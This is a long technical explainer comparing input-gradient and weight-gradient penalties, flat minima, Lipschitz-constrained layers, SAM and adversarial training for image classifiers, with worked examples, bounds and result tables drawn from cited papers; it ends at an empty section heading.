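When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the length of the loss gradient with respect to W is the length of the input times the length of the signal that backpropagation sends to the layer's output. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz and has no bias terms, neither the input nor the signal can grow as it passes through the network. With cross-entropy loss, the signal starts with a length of at most √2. If the images have length 1, each layer's gradient therefore has length at most √2, and the combined gradient of four layers has length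 at most √(4 × 2), or about 2.83. This bound can replace C in setting the scale of the noise.

Each layer's norm needs to be close to 1. With ten layers of norm 2, the bound on each layer's gradient is 512 times as large as with norm 1, and the noise is far larger than the gradient. With norms of ½, the bound is tiny, but the output barely depends on the input and training nearly stops. Orthogonal layers help because they preserve the length of the signal, which keeps real gradients closer to the bound. The gradients still shrink as the network learns while the noise stays the same, so Béthune and colleagues can also clip the loss gradient at the network's output, where it has only one number per class for each example.

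Béthune and colleagues compared their method with DP-SGD on nine tabular datasets, using AUROC, a score for ranking accuracy on which 100 is perfect. DP-SGD scored higher on six datasets, by at most one point on five and by 7.8 on the other. The new method scored higher on two, by 1.1 and 8.3 points, and the methods tied on one. The new method's main advantage is speed with large batches, because the computation needed to keep the layers 1-Lipschitz does not depend on the batch size. The same constraint makes it possible to certify robustness to changes in the input. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces the bias of clipping with a limit on which functions the network can learn.

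*StraightDP* (2026), a method for training a type of generative transformer privately, avoids this limit by bounding the network's internal activations instead of its Lipschitz constant. This bound improved private training even on its own, and the improvement grew with the amount of noise.

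## How are the two gradients related?

For a linear score f(x) = w·x, the input gradient is w and the weight gradient is x, so penalising the squared length of the weight gradient adds λ‖x‖² to the training objective. This term does not depend on w, so it has no effect on training. The weights (3, 4) and (300, 400) receive the same penalty, although the larger pair makes the score 100 times as sensitive to the input.

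The curvature of the loss does not depend on the slope either. Cicek and Soatto (2018), in *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, point out that for a linear classifier with squared error, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights is the covariance matrix of the data, whatever the weights are. Weight decay does limit the slope, because for a linear model the sum of squared weights is the squared length of the input gradient, as Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021) note in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*.

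Neural networks differ from this example because training penalties usually act on the loss instead of the score, and because several layers of weights multiply one another. Each difference makes the two gradients somewhat related.

### The factor that both gradients share

The loss of a linear score depends on x and w only through f. Let r be the derivative of the loss with respect to f, which for the squared loss (f − y)²/2 is the error f − y. The chain rule gives

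∇ₓ loss = r·w and ∇_w loss = r·x.

With w = (3, 4), x = (0.1, 0.2) and a target of 1, the score is 1.1 and the residual r is 0.1. The input gradient of the loss is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and the weight gradient is (0.01, 0.02), with length about 0.022. If the target were 1.09, r would be 0.01 and both gradients would be ten times shorter, but the slope of the score with respect to x would still be 5.

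A classifier has one such factor per class. With cross-entropy loss, these are the probability-based factors described earlier, which combine the rows of the Jacobian into the input gradient. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) show in *Why neural networks find simple solutions* that the same factors combine the weight gradients of the scores into the weight gradient of the loss. A confident correct answer makes these factors small, which shrinks both the input gradient and the weight gradient of the loss.

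### The first-layer inequality

A second link comes from the network's first layer, which computes z = W₁x. The later layers receive x only through z. Ma and Ying (2021) used this structure in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* to bound the input gradient by the weight gradient. Let u be the derivative of the loss with respect to z, which is the error signal that backpropagation sends to the first layer.

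1. Change W₁ by a small matrix E. Then z changes by Ex and the loss changes by u·(Ex). The entry of E in row i and column j contributes uᵢxⱼ times its own size, so ∇_{W₁} loss = uxᵀ. The Frobenius norm of this matrix is ‖u‖·‖x‖.
2. Change x by a small vector d. Then z changes by W₁d and the loss changes by u·(W₁d), which equals (W₁ᵀu)·d. So ∇ₓ loss = W₁ᵀu, and its length is at most ‖W₁‖·‖u‖.
3. Step 1 gives ‖u‖ = ‖∇_{W₁} loss‖ / ‖x‖. Putting this into step 2 gives

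‖∇ₓ loss‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖∇_{W₁} loss‖ / ‖x‖.

If the weight matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), its spectral norm is 6.71. For x = (1, 2) and u = (0.1, 0.2), the weight gradient has length 0.5, so the input gradient has length at most 1.5. The actual input gradient is (1.1, 1.0), with length 1.49. For u = (0.2, −0.1), the weight gradient's length and the bound are unchanged, but the input gradient is (0.2, −0.5), with length 0.54. The same proof works for an output score in place of the loss.

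The bound is of little use if ‖W₁‖ is large or ‖x‖ is close to zero. Preprocessing can make ‖x‖ small. For example, subtracting the average brightness from a uniformly grey image leaves values near zero. Including a bias vector in the first layer solves the problem of small ‖x‖. The gradient with respect to the bias is u, so the squared gradient norm of the whole first layer is ‖u‖²·(1 + ‖x‖²), and the divisor in the inequality becomes √(1 + ‖x‖²), which is at least 1.

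Both gradients must also belong to the same example. In a weight-gradient penalty, however, the gradients of different examples can cancel. Dherin and colleagues split the squared length of the batch gradient into the squared lengths of the single-example gradients and a sum of dot products between the gradients of different examples. The penalty limits the single-example gradients only when those dot products are small or positive.

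Weight sharing causes a similar problem. Ma and Ying count convolutional networks among the models with this structure, but their proof treats every entry of W₁ as a separate parameter. A convolution reuses each weight at many positions, so the gradient for that weight is a sum over those positions, and the terms can cancel. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) writes out this sum for the one-dimensional case. For example, the score f = w·(x₁ − x₂) applies one weight to two inputs, and at x = (1, 1) its weight gradient is 0 while its input gradient is (w, −w). The evidence for the connection in convolutional networks therefore comes more from measurements than from this proof.

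No similar inequality holds in the other direction. The network c·ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(x) outputs zero everywhere, so its input gradient is zero. But at x = 1, its derivative with respect to the weight inside the first ReLU is c, which can be as large as we like.

Cicek and Soatto looked for this gap in trained networks. They trained three networks, with 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 units per hidden layer respectively, to separate two crescents of points, and penalised them for changing their predictions when the inputs changed slightly. The networks had the same decision boundary and gave almost identical probabilities, so they were equally stable under input changes. Cicek and Soatto then changed the weights in small steps that increased the loss. Larger networks took more steps before the loss rose sharply.

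### One function, many weight gradients

Rescaling the weights can change the weight gradient without changing the input gradient. For example, the model f(x) = abx has input gradient ab. At x = 1, its derivatives with respect to the weights a and b are b and a, so the squared length of its weight gradient is a² + b². The weights (2, 2) and (20, 0.2) both give f(x) = 4x, but the squared length is 8 for the first pair and 400.04 for the second.

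The first-layer inequality holds with equality for both pairs. In the balanced case, the first weight and its derivative are both 2. In the other case, they are 20 and 0.2, so the product is 4 in both cases. A penalty on the first layer's gradient alone could therefore shrink towards zero, at weights such as (2000, 0.002), while the slope stayed at 4.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved the general version for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the output unchanged for every input. The gradient with respect to the first layer is divided by α, and the gradient with respect to the next is multiplied by α. Starting from any minimum with some curvature, this kind of rescaling can make the curvature arbitrarily large without changing the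 network's outputs, Lipschitz constant or adversarial examples.

Other definitions of flatness have the same defect. One uses the highest loss within a distance ε of the weights, much as SAM does. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its norm is ε and enlarge the next layer to compensate. A perturbation of size ε can then set the first layer to zero, which makes the network's output constant. Another definition uses the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low, and they proved that this volume is always infinite for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) concludes that, as things stand, calling a global minimum of an overparametrised ReLU network flat "has no meaning".

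Input gradients also depend on how the inputs are represented, as Dinh and colleagues note. For example, storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the gradient by 255. But networks that read the same images in the same units have comparable input gradients. Weight gradients are harder to compare, because networks with identical behaviour can have weights on entirely different scales.

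A possible repair is to remove the effect of rescaling before measuring flatness. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all rescaled copies of a network as a single point and proves a version of the first-layer inequality for the flatness of that point. In the two-weight model with positive weights, this leaves only the product s = ab. If we measure distance by the change in s, the model is the linear score s·x, and its weight gradient no longer depends on the slope, so the slope has to enter through the constant in the inequality. In Miyagawa's tests on two-layer ReLU networks, that constant grows with the largest product of incoming and outgoing weight length over the hidden units, once this product exceeds 1. The inequality held in all 28 runs that fitted the data, but these were small problems with four input dimensions and 25 training points.

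### Examples the network already fits

Suppose the training set contains the input x = 1 with the target 4. The functions 4x and 400x − 396 both fit this example exactly. The error r is zero for both, so the input gradient and the weight gradient of the loss are also zero, and penalising either gradient does not distinguish the two functions at this point. The first-layer inequality still holds, but it reduces to 0 ≤ 0. If x moves to 1.01 and the target stays at 4, the squared loss rises to 0.0008 for 4x and to 8 for 400x − 396.

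With cross-entropy, the factor r never reaches zero, but it comes close on examples the network has learned. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, tracked the input gradient of the loss for ImageNet photographs during training. The gradient fell early and stayed low for an image typical of its class, but remained high much longer for an unusual one. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) similarly reports that examples whose predictions are close to their labels barely influence the gradient of an upper bound on the loss's curvature. Penalties on the gradient of the loss therefore act mostly on examples the network has not yet learned.

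The curvature itself does not vanish at a perfect fit. For squared loss, the second derivative with respect to the weights has a part that multiplies the error, which disappears when r is zero, and a part built from the weight gradient of f, which stays. What remains gives

sum of the curvatures in all weight directions = average over the data of ‖∇_θ f(x)‖²,

an identity that both Ma and Ying and *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) derive. For the weights (2, 2) and (20, 0.2) it gives 8 and 400.04 again. Applying the first-layer inequality to f at every training input then yields a bound on the average slope. Ma and Ying describe it as a byproduct of their analysis, whose main result is a bound on the error on new data:

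average of ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) · flatness,

where "flatness" is their name for the sum of the curvatures, so a flat minimum has a small value. This inequality limits the slope of the network's output, which the gradient of the loss cannot do once the network fits the data. With cross-entropy an extra term remains and the identity fails, as Miyagawa acknowledges.

### Inputs outside the training set

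Small gradients at the training inputs don't guarantee small gradients elsewhere. Let f(x) = 1000·ReLU(x − 0.5), and suppose every training input is below 0.5. The unit is off at all of them, so the output's gradients with respect to the input and the weights are both zero. At x = 0.6 the output is 100 and the slope is 1,000. The product of the layer norms is also 1,000, so capping the norm of each layer would rule out this function whatever the training data.

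Ma and Ying can extend their bound a short distance beyond the training inputs, because a change to the input has the same effect as a change to the first layer's weights. For any small d,

W₁(x + d) = (W₁ + E)x, where E = W₁dxᵀ/‖x‖².

The size of E is at most ‖W₁‖·‖d‖/‖x‖. So if the weight gradient stays moderate for all weights within a distance ρ of the trained ones, the input gradient stays moderate for all inputs within ρ‖x‖/‖W₁‖ of x. For ‖W₁‖ = 2, ‖x‖ = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the distance in input space is 0.5.

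In the ReLU example, such an extension stops at x = 0.5. Moving there from the training input x = 0.4 has the same effect as raising the first weight from 1 to 1.25, which is where the unit switches on. The weight gradient is zero up to that point and jumps beyond it, so the assumption fails there and the bound does not apply any further out.

### Why the two gradients still move together

Rescaling can make the weight gradient of f as large as we like, but it cannot make it as small as we like. In the two-weight model, (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, so

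a² + b² ≥ 2|ab| = 2|s|,

where s is the slope, with equality when a and b are the same size. A slope of 4 requires a squared weight gradient of at least 8, and a slope of 40 requires at least 80. A penalty on the weight gradient of f therefore does press on the slope, and so does weight decay, which in this model is the same expression.

Depth strengthens the effect. For a chain of K weights, f(x) = a₁·a₂·…·a_K·x, the smallest possible squared norm of the weight gradient at x = 1 for a given slope s is K·|s|^(2 − 2/K). Doubling the slope leaves this minimum unchanged for K = 1 (the linear score), doubles it for K = 2, and multiplies it by about 3.5 for K = 10.

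Ordinary training imposes a limit of this kind even without a penalty. Near a perfect fit in the two-weight model, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − η(a² + b²). If η(a² + b²) is more than 2, the error grows and training moves away from the fit. With η = 0.1, training can settle only where a² + b² is at most 20, so the slope is at most 10. The weights (2, 2) meet the limit on a² + b², but (20, 0.2) do not.

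Ma and Ying proved a version for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch at each step. At a stable solution that fits the data exactly, the squared derivative of f with respect to any one weight, averaged over the data, is at most 2/η. Summed over a million weights with η = 0.1, this gives a limit of 20 million, which is too loose to be informative. Miyagawa makes the stronger assumption that no single step increases the expected squared distance from the solution, and obtains a limit of 2B/η, for batches of B examples, on the flatness that remains after removing the rescaling. This limit doesn't depend on the number of weights, and for B = 20 and η = 0.1 it is 400.

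The bound on the slope still contains ‖W₁‖, which rescaling could make huge, but Ma and Ying argue that training does not. In the two-weight model, a small gradient step changes a by −ηrb and b by −ηra, so a² and b² change by almost the same amount, −2ηrab. Their difference stays nearly constant, so training that starts from weights of similar size cannot drift to (20, 0.2). The same balance holds approximately between neighbouring layers of a ReLU network. In a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the average norm of W₁ was 1.03 at the start, 2.01 after 10,000 steps, 2.26 after 20,000 and 2.27 after 50,000. The factor ‖W₁‖² in the bound rose nearly fivefold before levelling off.

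They also measured both gradients of the output in many trained networks, using the same fully connected architecture and a convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10. Solutions with a small weight gradient also had a small input gradient, and the correlation was strong for both architectures. Higher learning rates and smaller batches reduced both gradients. All the networks came from ordinary training, so the correlation was not tested on networks with deliberately unbalanced weights.

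*Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) compares six-layer ReLU networks trained to remove noise from images of handwritten digits. The sharp solutions, found by the Adam optimiser with a small step size, amplified signals strongly at their intermediate layers. The flat solutions, found by stochastic gradient descent with a large step size, had low amplification at these layers.

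Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, varied network width instead of the training settings. They trained convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed and no explicit regularisation. As width grew, the average size of the input Jacobian at the training images rose until the network was just wide enough to fit every label, and then fell. The curvature of the loss in weight space and the product of the layer norms peaked near the same width. Having only just enough width to fit random labels is likely to make a network both steep in its inputs and sensitive in its weights, so the agreement need not mean that one quantity drives the other.

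### Geometric complexity

Dherin and colleagues define the geometric complexity of a network as its average input sensitivity, the mean of ‖J(x)‖²_F over the training data, which is the quantity that a Jacobian penalty limits. For a linear model, it is the sum of the squared weights. For a network with ten classes, it is at most 10L², where L is the Lipschitz constant, but L can be large even when the geometric complexity is small. For example, if all the training inputs are below 0.5, the function 1000·ReLU(x − 0.5) has a geometric complexity of 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 1,000.

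They extended the first-layer argument to every layer. At layer i, a small change to x alters the layer's input hᵢ, and a suitable change to that layer's weights has the same effect on everything that follows. Each layer gives its own inequality, and adding them up gives, for a network with one output,

‖∇ₓ f‖² ≤ ‖∇_θ f‖² / (T₁² + … + T_K²), with Tᵢ² = (1 + ‖hᵢ‖²) / (‖Wᵢ‖²·‖Jᵢ‖²),

where Jᵢ is the Jacobian of hᵢ with respect to x. The 1 in the numerator comes from the constant vector that each layer adds, and it drops out for layers without one.

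In the two-weight model at x = 1, T₁² is 1/a² and T₂² is 1/b². The bound is 8/0.5 = 16 for the weights (2, 2) and 400.04/25.0025 = 16 for (20, 0.2), and both equal the square of the true slope. Rescaling leaves the bound unchanged because the sum of the Tᵢ² changes by the same factor as the squared weight gradient. But lowering the weight gradient lowers the slope only if that sum does not fall just as fast, and it tends to fall when the layer norms grow. Those norms usually grow during training, so penalising the weight gradient probably constrains the slope most strongly early on.

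Dherin and colleagues tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Geometric complexity fell as they strengthened weight decay, Yoshida and Miyato's spectral norm penalty, or the penalty on the weight gradient of the loss. It also fell with higher learning rates and smaller batches, although all those networks reached zero training loss. This is good evidence that a weight-gradient penalty makes a network less steep on average around its training images. The average misses rare steep directions at unusual images and does not measure the largest slope elsewhere.

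### The penalties side by side

The table compares the two families and splits input-space methods into penalties and layer constraints. Rescaling whole layers leaves the product of their norms unchanged, but rescaling single units can change it, as in the earlier example of diag(0.1, 1) and diag(1, 0.1).

| | Input-gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation and 1-Lipschitz layers | Weight-gradient penalty |
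|---|---|---|---|
| What changes slightly | The input | The input | The weights |
| What stays fixed | The weights | The weights | The data |
| Where it applies | At the training inputs | At every input | At the current weights, for the training data |
| Does rescaling the weights matter? | No | Not for the true Lipschitz constant, but the product of layer norms can change | Yes, without upper limit |
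| Guarantee | None | An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, if the norm estimates are valid | None |
| Cost | About 1.7 to 4 times ordinary training | Extra work per layer, which for most methods does not depend on the batch size | About twice ordinary training |
| Typical purpose | Resistance to small input changes | Certified predictions and stable training of image generators | Accuracy on new data, and less reward hacking |

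## Does a flat loss in weight space protect against changed inputs?

A flat loss gives some protection against small input changes, but much less than training on altered inputs does. The protection also depends on whether the flat loss is the clean loss, measured on ordinary images, or the adversarial loss, measured on images that an attack has altered. Either can be flat around the trained weights while the other is steep. Weight-gradient penalties and SAM normally flatten the clean loss.

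### Training with SAM and no adversarial examples

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network on clean CIFAR-100 images with SAM, which minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights. They then attacked it using AutoAttack, with ℓ2 changes to the images of up to 32/255, or about 0.125. In the table, ρ is the distance over which SAM looks for worse weights, and the sizes beside adversarial training are the largest changes used in training.

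| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam optimiser | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Ordinary, stochastic gradient descent | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 up to 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 up to 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% |

SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised robust accuracy by a substantial 14 points over stochastic gradient descent, and clean accuracy rose as well. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a larger rise, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% comes from the weaker of their two baselines. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain.

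They suggest using SAM instead of adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most, but their own results with mild adversarial training weaken the case. Compared with SAM, training against changes of up to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points and more than doubled robust accuracy. SAM's clearest remaining advantage is speed, since it needs about twice the computation of ordinary training, while their ten-step adversarial training needs about ten times as much.

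The test radius is also small. At the slightly larger radius of 36/255, LipNeXt provably protects 44.1% of CIFAR-100 test images, more than SAM protected against known attacks, although LipNeXt's clean accuracy is much lower.

The benefit varies with the network and the kind of input change. On CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points of robust accuracy to the 18-layer network, but 2.4 to a wider residual network and 2.9 to a vision transformer. On images with fog, snow and other ordinary corruptions, SAM did slightly worse than stochastic gradient descent (32.6% against 34.9%), while two of its variants did slightly better. In a small language model that classifies film reviews, SAM cut the success rate of one word-replacement attack from 22.7% to 17.1%.

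### Why changing the weights is a weak substitute

A change to a layer's weights can have the same effect as a change to its input, as the first-layer inequality showed. But SAM computes one weight change for a whole batch, while an attacker chooses a separate change for each image. Suppose a weight change in the first layer has the same effect on image x as adding δ to it. For any other image x′, it has the same effect as adding

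δ · (x·x′)/‖x‖².

Every image in the batch therefore moves in the same direction δ, by an amount that depends on its similarity to x. Training against such shared changes does not cover most of the perturbations an attacker could choose.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of training in a toy problem with labels of +1 and −1. The first input feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and a small attack cannot change its sign. The other n features are noisy and average only η times the label, so an attack of size η can shift that average to zero. A linear classifier is more robust if it puts more weight on the first feature relative to the total weight on the noisy ones.

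Ordinary training gives a ratio of ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη). Adversarial training with ℓ∞ changes of size ε multiplies this ratio by η/(η − ε), and SAM with a small weight change of size ε multiplies it by about 1 + (2/3)ε². With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the ratio and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%. SAM would need a weight change of about 1.2 to double it, which is too large for an approximation that assumes small changes. The toy problem therefore explains why SAM helps a little, but not the size of the gain on CIFAR-100, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not carry over directly to deep networks.

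### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied flatness only in adversarially trained networks. Such networks often suffer from robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving on the training images but declines on new ones. In their baseline, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, attacks succeeded on 10.7% of training images and 62.8% of test images.

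They measured flatness as the average over random weight changes ν of

adversarial loss(θ + ν) − adversarial loss(θ).

They limited the weight change ν in each layer to half the size of that layer's weights, and attacked the images afresh for every ν. Because the limit scales with each layer's weights, their measure is insensitive to the rescaling that undermines other definitions of flatness. For example, when they doubled the weights of the convolutional layers, whose scale batch normalisation cancels, the largest curvature of the loss fell from 1,990 to 505, but robustness and their own measure barely changed.

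Across the trained networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images, so flatter networks were generally more robust. Measuring the flatness of the clean loss instead gave a correlation of only 0.27. This result offers little support for flattening the clean loss, as SAM does, to improve robustness.

The next table shows some of their methods. Lower values of the measure mean a flatter adversarial loss. Early stopping keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robustness on held-out images. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that favours wide valleys in the loss. Label smoothing trains the network on slightly softened labels.

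| Adversarial training with | Flatness measure | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| SiLU activations | 1.71 | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

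Entropy-SGD found the flattest solution in the table, yet with early stopping it was less robust than the one found by plain adversarial training. The network with SiLU activations was sharper than the baseline and slightly more robust. Label smoothing nearly halved the sharpness measure but added less than two points of robust accuracy at the end of training, largely because it made the network less confident in its mistakes without correcting many of them.

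Flatness seems to preserve robustness on new images, much as flat minima may preserve clean accuracy. The robustness comes from training on altered images. Stutz and colleagues found that the adversarial loss became sharper as overfitting set in and that stopping early gave flatter solutions, which fits this reading. This correlation cannot show which change causes the other, but methods chosen to improve flatness, such as weight clipping, also raised robust accuracy at the end of training.

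### Changing the images and the weights together

Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang introduced adversarial weight perturbation in 2020 to flatten the adversarial loss directly. It combines the objectives of adversarial training and SAM:

minimise over θ the maximum over allowed ν and δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ + ν).

1. Attack each image at the current weights to find δ.
2. Move the weights uphill on the loss of the altered images to find ν, which in each layer is at most a small fraction of the size of the weights.
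3. Update θ as SAM does, with the weight gradient at θ + ν, but on the altered images.

In Stutz and colleagues' tests, the method raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 37.2% to 45.7%. Early stopping alone raised the baseline to 45.4%, so most of the method's benefit came from avoiding robust overfitting. When both used early stopping, the method led by one point, or ten of the 1,000 test images.

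Zhang and colleagues also found modest gains on CIFAR-10 at their smaller attack size. Adding weight perturbation to ℓ2 adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7%. With ℓ∞ adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 79.5% to 80.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.0%.

### A robustness bound based on flatness

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, tried to derive a guarantee from flatness. They treat a classifier as a feature extractor, which turns the input x into a list of numbers φ(x), followed by a last layer with weight matrix W. Their measure, relative sharpness, multiplies the squared size of W by the sum of the curvatures of the loss with respect to W. For one example with cross-entropy loss it is

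κ = ‖W‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. A small κ means a flat loss. The argument has four steps.

1. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of length δ moves the features by at most Lδ.
2. The last layer is linear, so moving the features has the same effect on the scores as changing W. If the features have length at least r, the relative size of that change is at most Lδ/r.
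3. The resulting rise in the loss has a part proportional to the weight gradient, a part proportional to the curvature, and a smaller remainder.
4. At a minimum, Walter and colleagues set the gradient part to zero. The loss then rises by at most δ²L²κ/(2r²) plus a term in δ³.

The bound needs a Lipschitz constant for the feature extractor, so flatness in the last layer is not enough by itself. The bound is also local. Even if κ were zero, the δ³ term would still limit the radius within which it guarantees a low loss.

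Another problem with κ is that it falls as the network becomes more confident, whether or not its answer is correct. With two classes, the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) in the formula is 0.5 when both probabilities are 0.5 and about 0.02 when one of them is 0.99.

Walter and colleagues used this to make trained networks flatter without retraining them, by multiplying W by a factor s of up to 50. The scaling makes every prediction more confident but doesn't change which class scores highest. The two-class example used earlier to explain gradient masking shows the effect. In that example, the scores differ by 2, the difference has slope 5, and the decision boundary is 0.4 away.

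| Distance moved towards the boundary | Loss, s = 1 | Loss, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.3 | 0.474 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 5.007 |

With s = 10 the loss is almost flat for most of the way and then climbs steeply, but the answer still changes at 0.4. Walter and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 images along the path of a weak attack. The loss stayed nearly constant up to a point that differed between images, then rose abruptly. They call the flat regions basins, and found that wider basins went with lower relative sharpness at the clean image. The basins were still too small to stop an attack from changing the predicted label.

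They then tracked relative sharpness during a ten-step ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255. It peaked around the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, and then dropped almost to zero while the loss kept increasing. The attacked images ended up in broad flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley". The results were consistent across four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. So a flat loss at an image is not evidence that the network has classified it correctly.

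### The missing first-order term

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in the fourth step of this argument. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the examples is zero, but the gradients of individual examples usually are not. The guarantee concerns individual examples, so it must include the gradient term.

Opazo's counterexample has one input feature, two classes and three training examples, all at x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The classifier minimises its average loss by giving class 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score is then -1/3 for each class-1 example and 2/3 for the class-0 example, so the average gradient is zero. If x moves from 1 to 0.99, the loss on a class-1 example rises by 0.00232. The published bound allows a rise of only 0.000011, less than 1/210 of the actual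 rise. For a loss increase of at most 0.0001, the bound would certify a radius of 0.03, but a change of only 0.01 already exceeds that increase.

The gradient term also matters in trained networks. Opazo tested five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images, and moved each image's features a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For moves of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term allows in every case. At 0.1%, the gradient term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. Fitting the data better would not remove the problem, because the gradient and the curvature shrink almost in proportion as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

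Another defect of the measure is that it can differ between classifiers that make identical predictions. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every row of W does not change any prediction. Take a classifier with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for which ‖W‖² is 2. Adding (10, 0) to both rows gives (11, 0) and (9, 0), which raises ‖W‖² to 202 and makes relative sharpness, as Walter and colleagues compute it, 101 times as large. This defect makes a certified radius depend on an arbitrary choice, but does not by itself invalidate it.

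Such a shift does more damage when the measure is a training penalty. Opazo compared pairs of networks that made the same predictions but whose rows differed by such a shift, chosen to make the measure 100 times as large. After one training step with the penalty, the two networks in each of the 45 pairs made different predictions. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the measure kept their predictions the same. Shifts this large do not arise naturally. In the five ResNets, the average row inflated the measure by 10% to 12% at the start of training, and weight decay then shrank the excess.

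Opazo's repaired bound keeps the gradient and replaces ‖W‖ with D, the largest distance between any two rows of W. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, a feature change of length d raises the loss by at most

‖g‖ · d + (D²/8) · d².

Setting this equal to the allowed increase and solving for d gives the certified radius in feature space. For the counterexample, ‖g‖ is 0.231 and D is 0.693, so the radius for an increase of 0.0001 is about 0.0004, roughly a seventieth of the published radius. The repaired bound held in all of Opazo's tests on trained networks, and for very small changes it was only about 4% too high.

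Turning this into a radius for the input requires dividing by the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant L. The measured curvature also no longer appears, because D²/8 already accounts for the largest possible curvature. The result is close to Tsuzuku and colleagues' certificate, which also combines the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers with distances between the rows of the last one. The guarantee comes from controlling sensitivity to the input and no longer uses flatness in weight space.

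### Input penalties and weight penalties compared

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, compared the two families of penalties directly while studying why attack images made on one network fool another. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the ten-class Imagenette. They penalised the input gradient, the Jacobian or the weight gradient, or used SAM, with five strengths of each method. Every network kept at least 90% clean accuracy, so none became smooth by failing to learn its task.

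Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over images. All four methods generally reduced it, but the input-gradient and Jacobian penalties did so much more than the weight-gradient penalty and SAM, especially on CIFAR-10. They concluded that smoothing the loss in weight space also smooths it in input space, but that this effect is marginal and unstable.

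With ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, attack images made on a SAM-trained network fooled a separate ResNet-50 76.1% of the time, compared with 54.3% for images made on an ordinarily trained network. The input gradients of SAM-trained networks also aligned more closely with those of other networks. This suggests that SAM keeps many of the weaknesses that networks share, although the experiment did not measure how robust the SAM-trained networks were.

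### A flat path to a collapse

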